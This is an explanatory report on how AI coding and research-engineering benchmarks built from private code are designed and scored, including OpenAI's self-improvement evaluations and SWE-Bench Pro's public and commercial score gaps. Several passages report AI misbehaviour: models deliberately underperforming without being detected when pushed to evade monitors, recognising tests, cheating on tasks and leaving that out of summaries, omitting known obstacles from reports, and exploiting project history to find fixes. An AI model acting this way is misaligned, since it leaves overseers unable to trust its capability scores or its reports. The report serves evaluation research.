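| Model and setting | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 67.2% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, maximum effort | 61.5% | 34.1% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 56.1% | 27.7% |

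Jain warns readers to compare scores only within one version. A CursorBench score quoted without its version therefore means little.

### How unwritten knowledge changes the difficulty

People who work on a codebase know things that no task description contains, such as where similar bugs have appeared before or which shortcuts their colleagues accept. METR's experiment, which timed maintainers and outside contractors on the same issues, gives a rough idea of how much this knowledge matters. METR also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 several times on each issue.

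| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slight variant | 1 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. Issue 8 contained little more than the statement that a statistical procedure "does not reweight runs". A maintainer would know which weights this meant and where they belonged, but the contractor spent almost two hours on it and submitted a solution that needed changes. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, but the three models almost never got any credit for it in about 30 attempts.

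These differences affect how METR measures AI progress. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's formula for the chance of success can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the person's time, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The horizon of o1 was about 39 minutes. If β is 1, which is only an illustrative value, o1 should have an 89% chance on Issue 11 going by the maintainer's five minutes, but 30% going by the contractor's 93.

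Across the four issues in the table, the same calculation predicts an average success rate of 83% from the maintainers' times and 31% from the contractors'. o1 scored 43% on average, closer to the contractors' figure. METR likewise concluded that time horizons may correspond better to the work of people new to a codebase.

Four issues are too few to settle this. The contractors had to look up tools and statistical terms that the models already knew, while the models had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. The contractors' times may therefore have matched the models' results partly by chance.

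o1's time horizon was 39 minutes, but some models now have horizons above 16 hours, which *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) leaves out when it fits a trend to METR's data. The scale still depends on how long people take to do the tasks, of which there are now 228, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains. If METR's ratios between newcomers' and maintainers' times applied to longer work, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take a maintainer between one and three. The ratio probably shrinks on long tasks, because a newcomer has to learn the codebase only once.

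A failure on private code can thus mean that the agent lacked information any employee would have had. Meta's developers write some of this information down in files that explain their coding conventions and build system. Giving these files to an agent with basic tools raised its solve rate on Harvest by 6.4 percentage points. The files did not help an agent with about three times as many tools, apparently because it could find what it needed without them. Evaluators have to choose which of these agents to test based on whether they want to measure a newcomer's ability or an experienced colleague's.

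### Custom tools and commercial interests

Tests on a company's own code also measure how well the model works with that company's tools. Passerine could use only a handful of commands, which Google had built for its internal search, editing and testing systems. Some bug reports were written for people who had all of Google's usual tools, and the agent often began by trying a command it did not have. In Harvest, the most common language is Hack, which Meta created and few other companies use. Results on Harvest can help Meta choose a model for its own developers, but they are less useful to a company that writes Java.

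Cursor has a more direct interest in the results because it sells access to competing models and also develops its own. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a news article, reported that Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3%. In June 2026 the newsletter *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reported that SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the Grok models, was buying Cursor. Cursor's own model is in the ranking, so it is hard to accept the claim in Anthropic's customer story that supporting every major model makes Cursor an "unusually neutral judge".

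However, the published scores show no obvious favouritism. On Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.0, Composer 2.5 came 73rd of 81 combinations of model and effort setting, and the best Grok model came 20th. Cursor could still have a subtler advantage, because it chooses the tasks and graders and can tune its own model to the kind of work it tests. Cursor also disclosed that one Grok model had been trained on part of Cursor's code, and said this was unintentional.

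Meta's Benchmark Factory has a different bias, because it normally accepts a set of tasks only if stronger models, as judged by release order and public results, score higher than weaker ones. For one group of developers, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, which was too close. The agent that builds the benchmarks then looked for larger code changes and replaced 81 of the 96 tasks, and the scores became 67% and 59%.

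This helps produce a test that distinguishes between models. But it makes the benchmark weak evidence that public rankings hold on private code, because the method treats a contrary ranking as a likely fault. Shahidi and colleagues therefore froze the benchmarks and ran comparisons that had not been used to build them. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.5 was also the grader and might have favoured its own work. In the other comparison, which avoids that problem, Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% of tasks at high effort and 54.4% at low effort.

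### Private results in product launches

Many more companies test models on their own code than publish their method. Their results usually reach the public as short quotes in an AI developer's announcement. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the trading firm Jane Street reports "state-of-the-art performance on our internal coding benchmarks". Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, makes a similar claim about its "internal testing benchmark". Neither company gives a score, the number of tasks or the models compared. Cognition also praises clearer videos and reports, so its benchmark may measure how well an agent tests software rather than how well it writes code.

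Anthropic introduced customers' comments on Claude Fable 5 by explaining that the customers had run their own tests. Its later story about Cursor reports a score of 72.9% on CursorBench at maximum effort but doesn't give the benchmark's version. Cursor's leaderboard for version 3.2 lists 70.5% for the same model and setting. The two scores may come from different sets of tasks, but readers of the story cannot tell. A CursorBench score on another website is not independent confirmation, because the site may have copied Cursor's leaderboard, as Epoch AI says it does.

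A reader can reasonably conclude from such a quote that the customer tried the model on work it cares about and liked the result. This is some evidence that the model is good, especially if the customer then pays to use it in its own product. But the AI developer chooses whom to quote and has no reason to include a company that found the new model worse. "State-of-the-art" may also mean a lead of one point over a single rival.

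A full leaderboard is more useful than selected results, even when the tasks are secret, because it includes costs and unflattering scores. On CursorBench 4.0, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.0% at high effort for $3.97 per task and 57.8% at maximum effort for $13.43. A company choosing a model would learn more from a small test on its own code, and such tests are becoming easier to build. Shahidi and colleagues report that their system produced, within an hour, a 40-task benchmark that passed its checks, although it relied on testing infrastructure that Meta already had.

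## Evaluations that AI developers build from their own research code

Meta and Cursor test models on their own code mainly to choose or improve a coding tool. OpenAI does it to see whether a model could do the work of its research engineers, who write and run the experiments behind new models. A model that could do much of this work might speed up the development of later models, so OpenAI treats the ability as a safety risk.

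OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, covers "AI self-improvement" as well as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each one a "performant mid-career research engineer" as an assistant would. The next level, Critical, is roughly the full automation of AI research.

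The High threshold concerns the effect on a whole research organisation, which no test measures directly. OpenAI instead tests models on pieces of its engineers' work and publishes the results in system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that accompany new models. Five of OpenAI's tests use its own code or hardware.

| Test | Material | What the agent does | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
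| OpenAI PRs | Employees' pull requests | Makes a change that a person describes | 44% for o3 in April 2025 | Replaced by Monorepo-Bench |
| Monorepo-Bench | Changes to OpenAI's monorepo | Makes a change that a person describes | Near saturation by July 2026 | Dropped in July 2026 |
| OPQA | 20 bottlenecks in research and engineering | Explains what went wrong | At most 5.8% in the GPT-5.5 card | Dropped in July 2026 |
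| Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | 41 bugs in research experiments | Finds what made an experiment fail | 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra | In use |
| KernelGen 1P | OpenAI's own hardware | Writes fast code for it | "Strong" for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | In use |

### Making a change that someone else has described

OpenAI PRs, from 2025, works like SWE-bench, except that the code changes come from OpenAI employees' pull requests and a person writes a prompt describing each one. o3 scored 44% and o4-mini scored 39%, according to OpenAI's system card for the two models. Monorepo-Bench later used the same method.

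By July 2026, Monorepo-Bench was nearing saturation, with scores so high that they barely distinguished better models from worse ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives this as the reason for dropping the test. In the same document, OpenAI judges that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the High threshold.

A model can therefore make most of the changes that OpenAI's staff describe to it and still, in the company's view, fall short of a mid-career research engineer. This is plausible, because an engineer at that level also has to work out what needs changing, and in a task based on a pull request somebody has already done that. High scores could also partly reflect training on OpenAI's own code.

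### Finding out why an experiment failed

OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) used 20 bottlenecks that no one had yet diagnosed when they arose, each of which delayed a team at OpenAI by more than a day. The agent received code and records from the affected work and had to explain the cause, such as a bug or an unexpected loss of performance. No model in the GPT-5.5 system card scored above 5.8%.

The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation also tests diagnosis. It uses 41 real bugs from research experiments, which experienced OpenAI researchers had taken hours to days to fix. An invented example shows why such bugs take so long. A training run stops after a hardware fault and resumes from a saved copy of the model. The program restores the model but not the counter that controls the size of each training step. The steps suddenly become far too large, and the model gets worse. The researcher may first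 suspect the new data, then the faulty machine, and spend two days investigating both before looking at the code that resumes the run. An agent given the code and logs has to notice that the problem began at the restart and trace it to the counter that wasn't restored.

GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on this test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 78.05%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That is 32 of 41 bugs. GPT-5.5's score does not correspond to a whole number of bugs, so it probably reflects repeated attempts or partial credit, and OpenAI may have calculated the two scores differently. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so small differences between models are unreliable.

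OpenAI says 78.05% is below its indicative threshold for High capability. If the threshold is a whole number of bugs, a model must solve at least 33 of the 41 to reach it. The threshold is only indicative because finding bugs is one part of an engineer's job. OpenAI chose to test debugging partly because bugs waste computing time and delay research. It also expects debugging to improve earlier than other research skills, since it requires searching through a lot of information but not building anything new.

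OpenAI's descriptions of the test differ on what the model must do. In the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the test is whether models can "find and resolve" the bugs. In the November 2026 card for GPT-6.2, the model has to identify the cause of the failure. Someone who knows that a counter was not restored can usually fix it quickly, but other faults require a redesign. A score for diagnosis alone would therefore overstate how much of the researcher's work the agent can do.

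The agent also knows that something has gone wrong, because the test consists of failed experiments. In research, the most damaging bugs are often those that nobody notices. For example, if two training methods are accidentally given different data, the experiment finishes normally but leads to a believable, wrong conclusion about which method is better. The test cannot include bugs that researchers missed, because it is built from bugs they found.

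Six tasks in the evaluation come closer to this situation. In each, OpenAI had already found a misbehaving model or a faulty training environment, and the agent must rediscover the problem without being told what to look for. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether these six are among the 41 bugs, and it doesn't report a separate score for them in its text. A separate score would be useful because these tasks test whether a model can notice a problem as well as explain it.

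### Writing code for OpenAI's own chips

A kernel is a small program that does one calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. AI models repeat these calculations so often that a slightly faster kernel can save a lot of computing time. KernelGen 1P tests whether an agent can write kernels for hardware that OpenAI designed for itself ("1P" stands for "first party").

The agent receives a development environment, reference material on the hardware, and tests that check both the kernel's results and its speed. The agent's kernel has to produce correct results faster than a reference version. For example, if the reference takes 100 microseconds, a correct kernel that takes 70 is an improvement, but one that takes 20 fails if it rounds too coarsely.

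An agent can also cheat by doing the calculation on the computer's ordinary processor instead of the chip, or by interfering with the timing so that the kernel seems faster than it is. OpenAI counts these as invalid shortcuts. Hidden tests of ordinary bug fixes have less need for such rules because they usually check only what the program does, not how fast it runs.

Using its own hardware gives OpenAI some protection against contamination, because models have probably read many kernels for widely used chips, but little public code exists for a chip that only OpenAI uses. The agent must apply general knowledge to unfamiliar instructions and limits, as a new employee would. Although the setting is private and realistic, the tasks may have been written for the test, since OpenAI does not say that the kernels come from problems its engineers had to solve.

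OpenAI writes that both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra perform "strongly". Without a figure for how fast an experienced engineer's kernels are, readers cannot tell from this how close the models are to doing the engineer's job.

### What the low OPQA scores showed

OpenAI dropped OPQA along with Monorepo-Bench in July 2026, but for a different reason. OpenAI found on review that some of OPQA's 20 problems "were not solvable under test conditions". It does not say how many or why. A team that diagnosed a bottleneck could perhaps rerun part of an experiment, inspect live machines or ask the colleague who had changed a setting. An agent given only saved files could not solve a problem that depended on such evidence.

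A test with impossible problems makes a model look less capable than it is. This matters more in a test of dangerous capabilities than in a product comparison, because a developer that underestimates a model's ability to do AI research may apply too few safeguards, whereas a customer may just buy the wrong model.

How far it could have misled anyone depends on the number of impossible problems. If u of the 20 were unsolvable, the score on the rest was

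5.8% × 20 / (20 − u)

| Unsolvable problems | Score on the remaining problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 11.6% |
| 15 | 23.2% |

Even if half the problems were impossible, the best model in the GPT-5.5 card would have solved only about one in nine of the others. The conclusion that models could not reliably diagnose OpenAI's worst bottlenecks therefore probably holds. It would fail only if nearly all the problems were unsolvable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's word "some".

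GPT-5.5 scored no more than 5.8% on OPQA but had a median of 50.5% on the debugging evaluation, so the OPQA result does not show that models were poor at diagnosing research problems in general. Both tests used real problems from inside OpenAI that had taken skilled people hours or days. The OPQA bottlenecks were probably harder, since each had held up a whole team, but anyone who had seen only the OPQA result would have badly underestimated how well GPT-5.5 could handle an ordinary research bug.

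Low scores also made OPQA a poor measure of progress. When models solve about one problem in 20, a single lucky answer can change their ranking, and real improvement may not show up until models become much better. Most models already scored near the top of the scale on Monorepo-Bench, so for a while neither of OpenAI's two main tests on internal code could show much difference between models.

### The public tests in the new suite

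In the five-test suite that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, only the debugging evaluation and KernelGen 1P use private material. The other three tests are versions of public machine-learning exercises.

In NanoGPT, the agent gets one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and must train a small language model to a given level of accuracy as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

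score = (t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline

with a minimum of zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it needs just under 28% of the original time and is about 3.6 times as fast.

PostTrainBench Lite gives the agent five hours and one H100 to improve an open-source model at a particular skill, such as mathematics or programming. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the improved model matches the version that the model's developers trained to follow instructions. If the original model answers 20% of the questions correctly and the developers' version answers 70%, an agent that raises the original to 50% scores 0.6. The suite also includes MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems from data-science competitions, some from 2025 and 2026.

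These tests give the agent more freedom than debugging tasks do. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has to choose the data and the training method, run experiments and decide what to try next. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra often fell back on a few familiar strategies. At higher effort, models sometimes focused so narrowly on the target test that their results got worse. Debugging a problem with one known cause would not reveal such poor research decisions.

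The public tests are vulnerable to contamination because the models, datasets and many good solutions are public. OpenAI's use of both private and public tests therefore makes sense. The private tasks show how a model handles code it is less likely to have seen, while the public ones show more of the research process.

None of this work happens at the scale of a leading AI model. OpenAI notes that success at NanoGPT does not show that a model can plan and carry out a frontier training run. Those runs use many machines for long periods, and a bad decision can be very expensive. OpenAI can turn a past failure from such a run into a debugging task, but giving every model it tests a large cluster for several months would be impractical.

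### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in his blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model above the threshold that OpenAI has released to the public.

OpenAI used the same five tests and now labels the two private ones "Initial Stage" and the three public ones "Secondary Stage". The names suggest that the private tests are a first screen before the longer, more open-ended exercises. Mowshowitz was struck by a large jump on NanoGPT. He thinks the tests are too few to give a good picture alone, but sufficient when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model internally.

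According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI assessed Astra's behaviour before expanding its use inside the company. It also improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them. These precautions are necessary because a model skilled enough to be useful on research code could also do harm there, for example by changing the results of a safety test.

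A capability test can only support such decisions if the model performs as well as it can. In experiments where OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from cases where it instructed the model to do this, so the evidence shows that the model can underperform deliberately, not that it tends to. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. These findings make a low score for a model just below a threshold less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier.

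Internal tasks can help test behaviour as well as ability. OpenAI used more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's work with Codex to simulate how GPT-6 Astra would behave inside the company. OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. A large and varied set of real requests like this covers situations that few test writers would invent, and a model may be less likely to recognise it as a test.

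### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tested research ability

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have relied more on tasks written for testing. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes exercises such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Anthropic also surveyed 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It asked about a more junior job than OpenAI's mid-career engineer, but about replacing the person completely rather than providing an assistant.

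Google DeepMind's 2025 safety evaluations of Gemini 2.5 used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems that METR wrote and tested on human experts. Other developers can run RE-Bench and compare their models with the same experts, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this with OpenAI's 41 bugs. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both released far stronger models since these evaluations, so the results are weak evidence of what their current models can do.

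Anthropic's survey covers what neither kind of task can, because staff who use a model every day see how it handles vague requests, long projects and changes of plan. But they may be too enthusiastic about a new tool, or too confident that their own job is hard to automate, and 16 people at one company are a small sample. The survey is best used as a check on the tests. If a model passed nearly all of them and the engineers still could not delegate much work to it, the tests would be missing something important.

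### Research work that the tests leave out

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI sorted data on its researchers' use of agents into six phases of research, following a framework from Epoch AI. The table compares these phases with the tests in OpenAI's current suite.

| Phase | Tests with private material | Tests with public material |
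|---|---|---|
| Choosing research directions | None | None |
| Designing an approach | None | PostTrainBench Lite, and NanoGPT in part |
| Building code and datasets | KernelGen 1P | All three |
| Running experiments | Only trial runs of kernels | All three |
| Analysing results | The debugging evaluation, for failed experiments | Only as a guide to the agent's next attempt |
| Communicating findings | None | None |

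The gaps are partly unavoidable. Researchers can confirm the cause of a bug or measure whether a kernel is faster, but it may take years to learn whether a research question was worth asking, and experts can disagree even then. A company could collect old proposals and ask a model to predict which ones succeeded, but it would have no results for the proposals it rejected.

OpenAI's usage data suggest that the gaps also match the work its agents do least. Between January and August 2026, its researchers used agents more in every phase of their work, but still rarely for high-level planning. People still set the priorities and assessed the results. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

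OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June agents had contributed less than people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure the agents' activity, not its value, and include, for example, a day an agent spends on the wrong explanation for a bug. They therefore don't show that each researcher has the equivalent of three assistants.

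The High threshold depends on the value of that work, which in turn depends on the tasks that people still have to do. If agents take over a share s of researchers' work and do it k times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If debugging and implementation take half of a researcher's time and agents do them ten times as fast, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only double its speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. This calculation leaves out the extra experiments people might run once debugging took less time, and the limited supply of computing power. Still, near-perfect scores on debugging and kernel tasks would not by themselves mean that AI research was close to being automated.

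A score for finding bugs also does not measure whether a model reports honestly on its work. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles in reports on their work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had asked GPT-5.6 Sol for impossibly good results on machine-learning tasks. According to OpenAI, the model often cheated and then played this down or left it out of its summary. A research engineer who did that would take up more of their colleagues' time than a slower but candid one, because the colleagues would have to check everything.

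### Using unpublished research questions

People without access to an AI developer's code can still test agents on research that no model was trained on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge an approach too harshly when it differs from their own. But the outcome fits the pattern in OpenAI's data, in which agents do much of the implementation while people decide what to study and whether the answer is good. The test also includes a judgement of the answer's quality, which hidden tests and a list of known bugs cannot provide.

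Research groups can use this method without any company's permission. Any group with an unfinished project has a question, people who know the subject well enough to judge an answer, and probably some code that nobody else has seen. The main drawback is the time those experts need to read a whole piece of research instead of checking one diagnosis. Each question can also be used only for a limited time, because it becomes public when the group releases its paper. The group can then publish the question, the agents' work and the reasons for rejecting that work, which OpenAI is unlikely to do with the failures of its own experiments.

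## What a gap between public and private scores shows

A model that has memorised public code should do worse on code it has never seen. SWE-Bench Pro seems well suited to measuring this, since Scale AI built the public and commercial sets by the same method. In the second version of their paper, Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. Most of this 26-point gap probably comes from letting the model work longer on the public set, so it is weaker evidence of contamination than its size suggests.

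### Different limits on the two sets

In Scale's original runs, the agent had to stop after 50 turns, each typically a command and its output, or once it had spent $2 on a task. Deng and colleagues disclosed these limits in October 2025, in notes published with the benchmark's code, and acknowledged that the limits had held the models back. (The first version of the paper mentions a maximum of 200 turns.) Scale then reran the public tasks with up to 250 turns and no cost limit, and GPT-5's 41.8% comes from these later runs.

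GPT-5 scored 25.9% on the public set at the same high setting under the original limits, according to an appendix to the second version. Removing the limits therefore added 15.9 points with the same model and tasks. If the 15.7% on the commercial set also comes from a run under those limits, the like-for-like gap is 10.2 points, but Deng and colleagues do not state which limits applied.

The medium setting allows a safer comparison because both scores appear to come from the original runs. GPT-5 resolved 23.3% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the commercial ones, a gap of 8.4 points rather than 26.

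A gap between public and private scores can be badly misleading if the scores come from different runs. In the original runs, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 17.6% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the commercial ones, a gap of 8.5 points. Its score on Scale AI's current public leaderboard is 42.7%. Subtracting the original commercial score from this newer public score gives a gap of 33.6 points, about four times as large.

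The scaffold also affects scores. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares models on the public set using a bare command-line scaffold and OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of the tasks with the bare scaffold and 54.7% with Codex. For GPT-5, the difference was about 25 points, as large as the apparent gap between public and private code.

### Error margins

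Even with identical settings, each score depends on which tasks happen to be in the set. For a resolve rate p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin is

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 17.8% of the 276 commercial tasks, so its score has a margin of about 4.5 points either way. A gap combines the uncertainty of two scores, so if their margins are m₁ and m₂, the margin of the gap is √(m₁² + m₂²). Scale AI gives a margin of 3.1 points for GPT-5's public score, and the calculation used for Claude Opus 4.1 gives 4.2 points for GPT-5's commercial score, so the gap between them has a margin of 5.2 points.

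| Model, original runs | Public | Commercial | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 ± 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 ± 2.7 |

Only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 have gaps larger than the margin. All five models did worse on the commercial set, but they attempted the same tasks, so their lower scores are not five independent confirmations.

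The margins are also too narrow if the aim is to compare startups' code with open-source code in general. Tasks from one repository share a language, a build system and a style, so a model tends to do well or badly on many of them together. A standard correction multiplies each margin by

√(1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the average number of tasks per repository and r measures how much more alike results are within a repository than between repositories. Suppose r is 0.1, an invented but plausible value given how much scores vary between projects. The public set has about 66 tasks per repository, so GPT-5's margin there grows from 3.1 to 8.4 points. With about 15 tasks per repository, the commercial margin grows from 4.2 to 6.6.

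The gap's margin of error would then be almost 11 points, which is larger than the gap itself. GPT-5's lower score on the commercial set might be due only to which 29 projects Scale happened to choose. The public set has far more tasks than the commercial one, but they come from only 11 projects, so its score predicts performance on other projects of the same kind less reliably than the commercial score does.

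For very small tests the simple formula works poorly, and statisticians often use Wilson's interval instead:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

GPT-6 Astra found 32 of the 41 bugs in OpenAI's debugging evaluation, or 78%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is roughly 63% to 88%. If the 41 bugs are representative of the research bugs that OpenAI's engineers encounter, the model's true success rate could easily be above or below a threshold set slightly higher than 78%.

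### Scores from 2026

Models have improved greatly on both sets since those first runs. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads Scale's public leaderboard with 61.5%. The most recent figures for the commercial set come from Morph, a company that sells access to AI models and copied Scale's private leaderboard onto its SWE-bench Pro page in September 2026. In that copy, Muse Spark 1.1 scores 51.5%, more than three times GPT-5's score a year earlier, although Scale had changed the scaffold in between.

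The table covers the four models that Scale ran on both sets with the same newer scaffold, mini-swe-agent. The last column shows the odds of success on a public task divided by the odds on a commercial one, where a success rate of p gives odds of p/(1 − p). A value of 1 means the model did equally well on both.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 | 1.50 |
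| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 | 1.88 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 | 1.21 |

These gaps are more trustworthy than those in Morph's older rows. Morph compares GPT-5's commercial score of 14.9% with its public score of 41.8%, but the two scores were obtained with different limits and reasoning settings. Morph also calls Claude Opus 4.5's 22.5-point drop the sharpest in its table, although the table has larger gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

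GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public set but trailed it by 3.7 on the commercial one. Harder commercial tasks would not explain this reversal if the added difficulty affected both models equally. GPT-5.4 may have benefited more from familiarity with the public projects, or Opus 4.6 may be better at the kinds of work in the startups' code. But the 10.9-point swing has a margin of error of about 10 points, and it stands out partly because it is the largest among several pairs of models. CAIS also found that Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 on the public set, 56.7% to 50.5%, when both used the bare command-line scaffold. Scale's scaffold may therefore have contributed as much to the reversal as the difference in code.

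Neither leaderboard has a score for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Morph reports that Opus 5.5 had a public score of 89.9% in Anthropic's own run. Comparing that with a commercial score from Scale would repeat the original mistake, so nobody outside Scale can yet say how large the gap is for the strongest public models.

### What the remaining gap may consist of

Scale AI has explained the gap in two ways. Deng and colleagues take the lower commercial scores as a sign that company code is more complex. On the public leaderboard, Scale AI presents them as evidence that unseen code gives a more realistic measure of how well a model's skills generalise. The first explanation implies that the commercial tasks are harder and the second that the public scores may overstate models' ability, but either would fit the same two scores.

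Memory can raise the public score, and so can looking up the answer during the test. CAIS found that agents with an unrestricted command line could search GitHub for the fix or find it in the project history supplied with the task. Searching GitHub helps only with public code. If Scale left the project history in the commercial tasks too, it could inflate both scores without necessarily widening the gap.

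This is especially relevant to the newer scores. Morph cites a March 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6, using the mini-swe-agent scaffold, exploited the project history on 21 of 100 public tasks. The scaffold's developers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not published which version of the scaffold it used for its leaderboard.

Harder private tasks could produce the same gap even if the model had memorized nothing. Deng and colleagues found that models generally did better on Python and Go than on JavaScript and TypeScript. A model that solves 30% of tasks in the first two languages and 10% in the others would score 25% on a set with three quarters of its tasks in Python and Go, but 15% on a set with one quarter. That 10-point gap would come entirely from the mix of languages.

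Unfamiliar names and conventions are a separate difficulty. A startup might call its customers "seats" and keep its billing rules in a module named after a former product. These conventions slow down human newcomers too, as they did METR's contractors. This part of the gap is useful to a company that wants to use the model on its own code, but it does not mean the model memorised the public tasks.

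Broken tasks can push the scores apart in either direction, depending on whether the commercial set has more tests that are too strict or more that are too weak. Differences in settings add to all of this, so the observed gap can be written roughly as

gap = memory and lookup + difficulty + unfamiliarity + settings + broken tasks

One comparison measures the total gap on the left side but not the separate parts on the right, some of which may be negative. A gap of 8 points might come entirely from memory, entirely from a difference in difficulty, or from 15 points of memory offset by commercial tasks that are 7 points easier. A gap of zero would not rule out contamination either. The parts also interact, since remembering a fix raises the score only on tasks that the model would otherwise have failed.

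### Private code need not be hard

SRE-Bench shows that models can do very well on code they have never seen. It tests reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. According to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University that helped build it, experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs averaging 16,900 lines each. They compiled these into 262 versions, many with protections such as scrambled code and hidden text, and set 1,572 tasks.

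OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the problems on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If each of Sol's attempts had an independent 55.9% chance of success on every problem, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so its failures must have been concentrated on problems it could almost never solve. Astra solved nearly all of these too, although the programs were still private.

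Results within SRE-Bench also vary far more than SWE-Bench Pro's public and commercial scores do. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks for 66% of the versions of network programs, 44% of those involving file formats and 8% of the malware. It never completed all six for games, but averaged 3.5 tasks. All the programs were private, so differences in exposure cannot explain this spread.

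DAPLab reports that the best model before Astra fully solved 31.5% of the program versions and completed 61.4% of the individual tasks. OpenAI's figure for Sol, 55.9%, falls between the two. OpenAI may have used a different scoring rule or different settings, so Astra's 88.0% should be compared only with OpenAI's figure for Sol.

SRE-Bench's results undermine the assumption that models naturally score low on private code because they cannot rely on what they memorized. The results do not show that the startups' tasks are easy, since SRE-Bench uses programs written for a test, and reverse engineering differs from repairing a company's software.

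### Comparing an older model with a newer one

Evaluators sometimes compare the gap across models. The public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro appeared in September 2025, so only a model trained after that could have learned from the benchmark's own task descriptions. If the public and private sets stay the same, a larger gap in a newer model might seem to be a sign of contamination.

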